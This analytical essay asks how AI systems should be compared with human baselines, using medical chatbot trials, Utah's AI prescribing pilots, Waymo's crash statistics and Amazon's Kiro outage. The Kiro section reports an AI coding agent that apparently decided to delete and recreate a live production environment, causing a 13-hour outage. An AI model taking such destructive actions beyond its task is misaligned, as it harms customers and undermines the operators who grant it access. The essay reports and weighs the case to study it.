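| AMIE | Physicians' plans for the same patients | 100 adults | Physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective | Supervisors stopped no chats |

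### Therabot and the waiting list

The Therabot trial is good evidence that a supervised chatbot can be better than waiting. The trial might slightly overstate the gain over having no service, because people who expect a chatbot soon may put off looking for other help. Nearly 75 percent of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment, according to The Brighter Side of News' *World’s first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide ‘gold-standard’ care*. For most of them, a waiting list was probably close to the real alternative, at least in the short term.

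The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the therapy itself, because Therabot's users spent an average of six hours with it and people on the waiting list had nothing comparable. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a different therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone, and found no significant differences between the groups. Their trial was small and could have missed a moderate benefit.

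Heinz and colleagues' results also don't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. A later trial with 995 students compared another chatbot with group therapy and a waiting list. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that after 12 weeks, the chatbot had reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy and 2.15 points more than the waiting list. Group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did, so the chatbot's advantage over it is weak evidence that the chatbot could replace effective therapy.

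Therabot's safety record depends on the staff who supervised it. The reported average implies that the 106 people given the chatbot sent about 26,000 messages. If so, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. Some of the corrected replies gave medical advice that Therabot should not have given. A public chatbot with the same error rate and no staff supervision would leave such replies uncorrected.

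### Penda and usual care

Penda's first study is unusual in recording how often clinicians made mistakes without AI. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The published reductions imply that the reviewers found a diagnostic error in about 35 percent of visits without AI and 29 percent with it, and a treatment error in about 57 percent without AI and 49 percent with it.

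Those figures are uncertain, partly because two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error. The reviewers also judged only the written record, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so part of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others said they did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

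Penda also ran the software silently for the clinicians in the control group, which showed what warnings they would have received. In three of that group's five safety reports, the hidden warnings might have prevented the mistake. One concerned a young adult with chest pain who died. In the AI group, three reports involved warnings that clinicians had missed or not acted on, including one about an infant who died early in the rollout, when the alerts did not appear reliably. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

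The second study measured whether treatment failed within 14 days. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the AI group's patients and 9 percent of the control group's. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The result is compatible with either a modest benefit or a small harm.

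Both the paper and NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) call the tool safe. But even if AI caused none of the serious events among the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group, the true rate of serious events caused by AI could be as high as one in 1,600. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 250 events. Agweyu and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of equal safety.

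Usual care at Penda was also a strong baseline. The clinics already had regular audits and performance feedback, and clinicians had been able to consult an earlier version of the AI since February 2024. Some clinicians in the control group may have learned from it, which would make the new tool's benefit look smaller.

These results support giving the tool to clinicians like Penda's, but they are not evidence for letting patients use it alone. When experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts, they judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician could overrule that advice, though the experts also thought clinicians had responded wrongly to 716 of the alerts.

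Visit length also matters for people who can't get an appointment. In the first study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13 without. At that pace, a clinician would see about a fifth fewer patients, and some of the people turned away might get no care. The second study found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may have disappeared as the tool became faster and clinicians got used to it.

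### AMIE and physicians

Patients described their symptoms to AMIE, Google's AI chatbot, up to five days before an appointment. Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for a preset safety reason, but they corrected or added to as many as six chats, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

The patients could then discuss AMIE's suggestions with their physician. The physician's diagnosis, which serves as the baseline, may therefore reflect AMIE's, and this would make the two look more alike. All the patients used AMIE, so the study can't show whether it improved anyone's health.

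*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, with 120 telehealth consultations divided equally among four groups. Physicians scored 84 percent for their lists of possible diagnoses and 90 percent for treatment plans, against 73 and 82 percent for Google's newer "AI co-clinician". The confidence intervals overlap, but physicians did at least as well in every area, and some of the largest gaps were in empathy and taking a thorough medical history.

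These scores are most relevant to someone who could see a physician now. Medical Economics (2026) cites survey data, quoted by the AI company Doctronic, that put the average wait for a new patient appointment in major US cities at about 26 days. For these patients, the fair comparison is between the chatbot today and a physician in about 26 days, counting any harm from leaving the illness untreated until then.

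### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has begun to let AI systems prescribe under state supervision. Doctronic's pilot started in January 2026 and covers renewals of 191 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state added in October, for acne treatments, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans.

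Nolla Health runs the acne service, a one-year pilot limited to treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives a starting price of $4.99 a month and describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions after it makes them. After that, they check a weekly sample.

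This mainly records the AI's errors, as judged by a physician who has already seen its answer. It doesn't record what the physician would have prescribed independently, how often physicians make mistakes with similar patients, or what the patients would have done without the service. A small number of cases also can't rule out rare serious errors. If physicians found none in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. If they found none in 500, it could be about 0.6 percent.

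In the first results from Doctronic's pilot, which cover five months, its AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Clinicians who reviewed the recommendations mostly agreed with them. Utah's medical licensing board had asked for the pilot to be suspended, but the state's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation.

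Agreement between an AI and a clinician is only partly reassuring, because both can be wrong and a busy clinician may approve a reasonable-looking suggestion without checking it closely. How often they agree also depends on what they are judging. Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians*, a study of 500 urgent care visits, reports agreement on 99.2 percent of treatment plans but only 81 percent of main diagnoses.

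The case for the renewal pilot depends partly on what happens to patients without it. A Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that failure to take medication as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. But people also stop taking medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and faster renewals would do little about those. Still, going without heart medication can be far more dangerous than going without acne cream, so a comparison with no service supports renewals more strongly than it supports Nolla's service.

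Utah's AI office has also considered whether to require that Doctronic have access to a patient's medical record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of access against the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. That is a fair way to compare the pilot with existing practice. But if access to records would prevent mistakes with little added burden, the best feasible alternative would include it, even if many clinicians renew prescriptions without it.

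Utah could collect a proper comparison fairly cheaply. For a random share of cases, a physician could decide before seeing the AI's answer, and a second physician could judge both decisions without knowing which was which. The services could also ask applicants what they would otherwise have done. State officials have promised to track how quickly patients get refills, whether they take their medicine, and safety outcomes. If the state offered the renewal service to some eligible patients a few months later than others, comparing the two groups on those measures would show what the service had changed.

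### Chatbots and suicidal crises

People also talk to chatbots about suicide, sometimes when they have told nobody else. A count of these conversations measures how often people disclose such thoughts and how well the company detects them. It doesn't measure harm, because a conversation may help someone, make things worse or change nothing. In the Therabot trial, staff were reading the messages, so they could respond to expressions of suicidal thoughts. They had no equivalent messages from people on the waiting list, so we can't tell from the 15 interventions whether such crises were more common with the chatbot.

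Deaths after chatbot use need a comparison too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them die by suicide in a year. If the suicide rate among similar people who didn't use it was 10 in 100,000 over the same period, we would expect 1,000 deaths, and the chatbot would have had no net effect. If that rate was 13 in 100,000, there were 300 fewer deaths among users than expected, and if it was 7 in 100,000, there were 300 more.

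Finding people similar to the chatbot's users is hard. Distress can lead someone to a chatbot and also raise their risk of suicide, so comparing users with the general population could make the chatbot look more dangerous than it is, while comparing them with psychiatric patients could make it look safer than it is. Existing trials help little because many exclude people with severe or high-risk conditions, as *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy* points out. Deaths are also too rare for a trial of a few hundred people to detect a difference. A company could instead introduce a safety improvement to randomly chosen groups of users at different times and compare how many in each group contact a crisis service or reach emergency care.

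The missing comparison doesn't excuse harmful replies. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* describes research in which general chatbots used as therapists often missed signs of suicidal thoughts and occasionally gave harmful responses. If the person would have told nobody, a missed sign may leave them no worse off than having no service, but a reply that encourages self-harm or discourages them from seeking help can leave them worse off.

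Missing a warning sign can still be a serious fault when a better response was feasible. According to CrisisTalk, Therabot's designers built in three safeguards for high-risk chats, and the chatbot tries to offer crisis support while the conversation continues. Investigators can compare a harmful reply with that kind of response, or with a fixed standard, without knowing the chatbot's effect on all its users. They would still need evidence from the individual case to show that the reply contributed to a death, just as they would to trace a software failure to one piece of AI-written code.

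## Driverless taxis: rebuilding a human crash rate from incomplete records

Without a driverless taxi, a person would usually have driven the passenger, whereas nobody knows what most users of a medical chatbot would have done without it. But the records of how often people crash are incomplete. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published the most detailed attempt to fill the gaps. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers under every reasonable estimate of the human rate, though the size of the difference varies a good deal between estimates.

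### Why the two sets of records don't match

Most US data on human crashes come from the police, who record only crashes above a certain level of damage. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) gives thresholds of $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California, while in Pennsylvania a crash qualifies only if a vehicle needs towing. Many drivers also don't report crashes that qualify, some to avoid higher insurance premiums. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that the police never hear about 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and 32 percent of those that injure someone.

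Driverless operators have had to report much more than human drivers. From 2021, NHTSA required them to report any contact that caused, or allegedly caused, damage or injury, and it didn't bring this threshold closer to those for police reports until June 2025. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

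Waymo's crash records can't be compared directly with those of human drivers, because the human records include only crashes reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in about 50 million driverless miles, or 7.4 per million miles. That is 80 percent higher than the rate of 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. But in *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 64 of the 372 crashes to the police. Those 64 crashes give Waymo a rate of 1.3 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate.

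### Building the human benchmark

Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, start by choosing outcomes that both sets of records describe in the same way, such as a reported injury or an inflated airbag. They advise against comparing crashes that required a tow, because a driverless car may need one after a light knock to a sensor.

They then count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo's rate goes up each time one of its cars is in a crash, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Several earlier studies counted crashes instead, which made human drivers look much safer than they were.

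The human figures also have to cover similar driving. Waymo's service ran passenger cars on ordinary streets, so Scanlon and colleagues left out motorways, lorries and motorcycles. In San Francisco, leaving out motorways raised the crash rate for passenger vehicles by a third.

The next step is to add unreported crashes. Here is the calculation for injury crashes in San Francisco County in 2022.

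| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Passenger vehicles in police-reported injury crashes on ordinary streets | 3,426 |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, all assumed to be reported | 34 |
| Vehicles in non-fatal injury crashes | 3,392 |
| The same, if police heard about 68.1 percent of them (3,392 / 0.681) | 4,981 |
| Corrected total, including fatal crashes | 5,015 |
| Miles driven | 862 million |
| Vehicles in injury crashes per million miles | 5.8 |

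Without the correction, the rate would have been about 4.0. The 68.1 percent comes from a national estimate based partly on a telephone survey, and the true share in San Francisco may differ.

The correction is much less reliable for minor crashes. One estimate is that police miss 60 percent of crashes that only damage property, which means multiplying the recorded number by 2.5. Another estimate, from a study that used cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars, is 84 percent, which means multiplying by 6.25. The US rate for crashes of any severity is 8.9 per million miles with the first estimate and 19.8 with the second. Waymo's main results therefore leave out minor crashes.

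Finally, some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. Suppose human drivers have eight injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. The city's average is 3.5. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, human drivers with the same split would have a rate of 6.5. *Dynamic benchmarks* describes how Waymo reweights the human rate this way. For San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, the benchmarks Waymo now uses for injury crashes are 8 to 15 percent higher than the county rates for 2022, probably in part because of this reweighting.

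### Results to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 79–85% lower |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | 77–85% lower |
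| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | 85–99% lower |

The intervals are based on the Waymo crash counts that the company's percentages imply (183, 80 and 3). They account for chance variation in those counts but not for errors in the human benchmark, which could easily matter more.

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers the first 56.7 million miles. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites the study's finding of 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmarks.

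The gains vary greatly by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with a predicted 169. Software can keep a car from running a red light, but it has less influence over whether another driver hits the car from behind.

### Checks from outside the company

Waymo's employees built the benchmark and run the comparison, and the company gains if the results look good. But Waymo publishes its crash lists and mileage for others to check, and academic journals have reviewed the methods. Other researchers have reached similar results in different ways.

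Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers. They removed trivial crashes from the driverless total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They kept doubtful cases in the driverless total. Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with a known, non-fatal injury, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), based on only 14 Waymo crashes. The severity of seven others was unknown, but even if all seven had injured someone, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 72 percent lower than the human rate.

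The results for single cities are less stable. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was 1.56 per million miles, only 35 percent below the human rate of 2.4. Scanlon and colleagues' human rate for police-reported crashes in San Francisco County was 5.86, which would make the reduction 73 percent. IIHS used a wider urban area, which probably includes many quieter streets where Waymo did little driving. Both human rates may also be too low, because California's database doesn't include every crash that only damaged property. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but that result depends on two crashes.

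The IIHS check isn't fully independent, because it uses Waymo's own mileage. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo staff on *RAVE checklist* (2025), a set of recommendations for studies of this kind. But Waymo's cars would match the human rate of injury crashes per mile only if the company had overstated its mileage more than fivefold.

Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reports, since people who want money for damage have a reason to come forward. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims made against drivers by other people. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Claims are a narrower measure than crashes, because the victim normally has to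 believe that the other driver was at fault. A Waymo car hit from behind while waiting at a light will seldom lead to a claim against Waymo. That probably helps explain why the reduction is larger than in the crash data.

### Routes, weather, empty cars and remote help

Critics object that Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive. The reweighting corrects for the part of town but not for the kind of street. In the IIHS data, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, though nearly a quarter of the human records had no speed limit. If Waymo's cars spend more of their time on slow streets, that alone would prevent some serious injuries. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Waymo also reports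 71 percent fewer injury crashes in Phoenix, where many of the streets are wide and fast.

Wet weather explains little of Waymo's advantage. Waymo can stop its service in a storm while people keep driving, and Claims Journal (2026) mentions a suspension in Atlanta because of floods. But only 5 percent of the human crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. Removing all of them, while still counting the miles people drove in the rain, would reduce Waymo's advantage from 68 to 67 percent. None of the cities gets much snow, so neither set of figures is evidence about snowy winters in cities like Chicago.

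Many of Waymo's cars are empty when they crash, so fewer people can be hurt. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Six of those caused an injury or were of unknown severity, compared with 15 of the other 33. If every car had carried passengers and the higher share had applied to all 64 crashes, Waymo's rate for such crashes would have been about 66 percent below the human rate instead of 75 percent. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

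Empty journeys also add traffic, but at Waymo's current crash rate, injury crashes fall overall if every 100 driverless miles, including empty ones, replace at least 18 miles of human driving. Rides that replace train journeys add crashes. Because the result depends on what each ride replaces, Waymo's crash rate doesn't support its claim that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent to cancel the benefit.

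Remote staff sometimes advise a Waymo car that can't make sense of a scene, so Waymo's crash rate isn't evidence that software alone drives better than people. The rate is still useful for judging safety, because passengers and pedestrians are exposed to the whole service, including its staff, just as account owners were exposed to the whole of Meta's recovery process. A company that cut its remote staff would need new evidence that its service was still as safe.

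The main limit is that the figures cover only one company. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. An earlier San Francisco comparison, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), had mileage for Cruise, a rival that stopped its driverless service in October 2023. It found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human Uber drivers, while Cruise's was much higher. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every operator by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, but it can't show whether any of them crashes more often than people do.

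### Too few miles to compare deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that the 271 million miles Waymo's cars have driven are too few for a reliable comparison with human drivers. Human drivers on ordinary US streets are involved in about 18 fatal crashes per billion miles, so average drivers would have been in about five over that distance. Scanlon and colleagues calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to have an 80 percent chance of showing a significant difference.

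| True rate of fatal crashes, compared with human drivers | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% lower | 340 million |
| 75% lower | 560 million |
| 50% lower | 1.45 billion |
| 25% lower | 6.4 billion |

IIHS found no fatal crashes among driverless cars from 2021 to 2024, but at the human rate Waymo's cars would have had only about one. Waymo has simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only driverless cars would cause. The fall in serious injuries is better evidence, and it makes a higher death rate unlikely.

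### Which human driver?

Waymo's benchmark covers everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) proposes a more demanding comparison, with a "nominal safe driver", and observes that the safety of driverless cars "would not be in question" if the only test were against drivers at their worst. In simulations, Waymo still compares its software with an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

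As a hypothetical example, if impaired or distracted people drove 10 percent of the miles and had 40 percent of the injury crashes, everyone else would have 60 percent of the crashes in 90 percent of the miles. Everyone else's injury crash rate would then be two-thirds of the average.

Modern safety aids make a smaller difference. In the Swiss Re study, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than people in the newest cars, only slightly less than its advantage over drivers in general. These figures imply that people in the newest cars had about 14 percent fewer property claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than the average driver. That is plausible, since automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes.

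| Human baseline | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate of 0.67 is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver in the same areas | 3.77 | 82% |
| The same, in the newest cars (20% fewer crashes) | 3.02 | 78% |
| The same, without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Sober and attentive driver (invented shares) | 2.51 | 73% |
| Average driver on ordinary streets nationwide | 1.76 | 62% |
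| Sober, attentive, in the newest cars and uncorrected | 1.37 | 51% |

Even in the last row, which combines three assumptions unfavourable to Waymo, its cars have about half as many injury crashes as human drivers. Careful drivers would need a crash rate 82 percent below the average to match Waymo's cars.

For many passengers the alternative is a taxi driver, but public data on taxi crashes are poor. Cruise's *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark* reports on a study of 5.6 million miles driven by human ride-hail drivers, with a rate for San Francisco of 64.9 crashes per million miles. Scanlon and colleagues' corrected rates for all the city's drivers, counting any damage, were 10.5 and 17.6. The study's rate is probably higher because its recording equipment picked up small contacts that drivers never mention, not because ride-hail drivers crash four to six times as often as everyone else.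 An operator that compared only its more serious crashes with the 64.9 figure would look extremely safe.

### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

British law sets a higher standard than the average driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles with two aims. Driverless vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads should be safer than they would have been without these vehicles, which is a counterfactual comparison.

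Before the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted driverless vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it.

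The government asked for evidence in the summer of 2025 and published ten draft principles in June 2026, a month after launching a pilot programme. BIBA (2026), which represents insurance brokers, expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027. The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers rather than above it, partly because a draft United Nations regulation uses nearly the same words. The government also worries that a stricter rule would delay vehicles that could prevent injuries.

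The draft defines careful and competent driving by a list of behaviours rather than a crash rate. Officials can test these behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic laws and adapting to the weather, before a vehicle carries anyone. The government rejected a numerical target because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one, and because crash figures arrive only after the decision to allow it on the road. These are good reasons, but a car could behave well in every test and still have a rare, dangerous fault. The government assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as careful drivers do. Only crash data can confirm that, and according to the consultation, some British police forces have had problems recording collisions.

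This standard mentions human drivers but works much like a fixed one. If more people started using their phones at the wheel, the average driver would become easier to beat, but a careful and competent driver would not. The draft also says any comparison should use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in similar places and conditions. Waymo's published comparison with all drivers in American cities would not qualify. China seems to have chosen a less specific test. From July 2027, manufacturers there must ensure that their systems match the safety of human drivers, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

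### The railway rule: at least as good overall

Railway engineers often use a purely comparative rule from France called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). It requires a new rail system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent system already in use, much like a non-inferiority test with no margin for being worse. Because the rule applies to overall safety, engineers can accept more of one risk in exchange for less of another. For example, a driverless train might be slower to notice a person on the track but never pass a red signal.

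The rule suits railways because operators keep detailed accident records and the existing system is already very safe. Road traffic lacks such detailed records and is not as safe. If a regulator applied the rule to driverless taxis and treated average human driving as the existing system, it would approve any company that could show a crash rate below the average for all drivers, including drunk ones.

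Offsetting one risk against another is also more controversial on the road, because different people bear the risks. A driverless taxi could protect its passengers better than a human driver while hitting more cyclists, and still be safer overall. Under the British draft, vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Waymo's own figures show no such trade-off, with 86 percent fewer crashes that injure cyclists and 93 percent fewer that injure pedestrians.

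### Is it enough to beat the average?

The argument for accepting a system that is only somewhat safer than the average driver is that people are injured while a city waits for a better one. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes a year on trips that driverless taxis could take over. Taxis that are 20 percent safer would prevent 200 a year. If a city bans them for five years until an 80 percent safer version is ready, it will fail to prevent 1,000 crashes over that period. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which modelled this choice and found that earlier use could prevent more harm.

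That argument assumes that early use doesn't delay the better version. Teoh and colleagues recall that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a Cruise car dragged one in 2023, and that these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes. If a similar scandal delayed the safer taxis by two years, the city would have 1,600 crashes that those taxis would have prevented, more than it had avoided by starting early.

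Switching to a driverless taxi can also raise a careful driver's risk. With the invented shares used earlier, a taxi with three injury crashes per million miles would have about 20 percent fewer such crashes than the average driver, but about 20 percent more than a sober and attentive one. Someone who would otherwise have driven home drunk would be much safer in the taxi. Pedestrians have no say in these choices, but they would benefit if the taxi mostly replaced bad drivers.

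A better-than-average crash rate wouldn't excuse an avoidable fault, either. US investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. We can't tell from the company's 82 percent advantage whether better software would have slowed the car sooner.

The average driver is a reasonable baseline for deciding whether driverless taxis have made a city's roads safer, and Waymo's very probably have where they replaced human driving. But beating the average driver is too weak to be the only condition for letting a new company operate. A company with three injury crashes per million miles would meet that condition in Waymo's cities, even though its injury crash rate would be more than four times Waymo's. Under the railway rule, the regulator could treat the taxis already on the road as the existing system, and the new company would fail.

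## AI coding tools: "a person could have made the same mistake"

Researchers can compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers because both have crash and mileage records, though incomplete ones. Software companies seldom publish how many changes their engineers make to live systems, or how many of those changes cause an outage. So when an AI coding tool breaks something, people argue about whether an engineer would have done better, but they don't know how often engineers fail. Amazon and the *Financial Times* had such an argument in February 2026.

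### A 13-hour outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, offers Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. In mid-December 2025, it stopped working in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises what four people told the *Financial Times*. By their account, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to the system. Kiro can act on its own as well as write code, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

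According to the same report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, though they normally would have.

Amazon blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could have happened with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting. No customers had contacted Amazon about the outage. The company has since required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

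Both accounts include an engineer with too much access. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. In a statement carried by The Standard, AWS called the event "brief" but didn't say how long it lasted. The *Financial Times* also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon but didn't address whether AI was involved.

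### User error or AI error?

If the sources are right, the Amazon outage needed both the excessive permissions and Kiro's choice to delete the environment. With narrower permissions, Kiro couldn't have deleted it, and if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, the permissions would have done no harm that day. Amazon's phrase "user error, not AI" implies that the user or the AI, but not both, can have caused the outage. Meta's defence that a separate code path had failed has the same weakness.

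Any count of AI failures depends on how people classify such cases. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, treats the outage as an AI malfunction. Its AI-generated summary refers to "unauthorized changes", although the engineers had reportedly allowed Kiro to make them. Under Amazon's classification, the count would be zero. Either classification could support a fair comparison if investigators also applied it to people. For example, if an outage counts as an access problem when Kiro used excessive permissions, it should also count as one when an engineer did.

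### Could have, would have, as often

"A person could have made the same mistake" is easily confused with two stronger claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Public evidence in the Kiro case |
|---|---|---|
| A person could have done it | What the engineer's permissions allowed | Amazon's statement, which is plausible |
| A person would have done it | What engineers do when they get the same task, access and approval rules | None |
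| People do it as often | Outages per change, for AI and manual changes of similar risk | Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI |

Amazon's statement supports only the claim that a person could have made the same mistake. Kiro had the engineer's permissions, so the engineer could almost certainly have deleted the environment by hand. This point is useful for preventing another outage, because tighter permissions would restrict both Kiro and the engineer. But it is a very weak defence of the tool, since a person can do nearly anything that software does through their account.

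It is much less certain that an engineer would have done it. Brent Ellis, an analyst quoted by Tech Brew (2026), says people know what they should and should not do, whereas an AI "will use whatever resources it has access to" to reach its goal. Overly broad permissions may cause little trouble for years if the people who hold them rarely use them fully. Most engineers would probably have hesitated to delete a live service. But engineers do sometimes rebuild a broken system from scratch, and the public accounts don't describe the problem Kiro was trying to fix.

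Amazon could test this by recreating the system in a safe environment and giving the original task to 20 engineers who haven't heard about the outage. It should also give Kiro the task 20 times, because an AI agent may act differently each time. If two engineers and 15 runs of Kiro deleted the system, the tool would be the main problem. If 12 engineers deleted it, the main problem would be the task or its instructions.

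The test would also need to use the approval rules that applied to engineers. If an engineer making the change by hand would have needed a colleague's approval, the baseline is an engineer and a colleague who might have refused. If the faulty permissions also let engineers skip that step, the baseline is an engineer working alone. Amazon hasn't said whether engineers needed approval.

Asking engineers what they would have done is a poor substitute. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, warn that experts who look back at an AI's error may be wrongly confident that they would have avoided it. Anyone who reads about the deletion now already knows that it led to a long outage.

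To show that people fail as often, a company needs failure rates for both people and AI tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI tools made 10,000 changes to live systems and caused two outages, while engineers made 300,000 changes by hand and caused 30. The AI rate is then two outages per 10,000 changes, and the engineers' rate is one. But with only two AI outages, the 95 percent confidence interval for the AI rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 per 10,000. The company could truthfully report no good evidence that AI made more mistakes, even if AI's real rate was several times the engineers'. Amazon already reviews incidents through its Correction of Error process. To estimate both rates, it would also need to count the changes made each way and sort them by risk.

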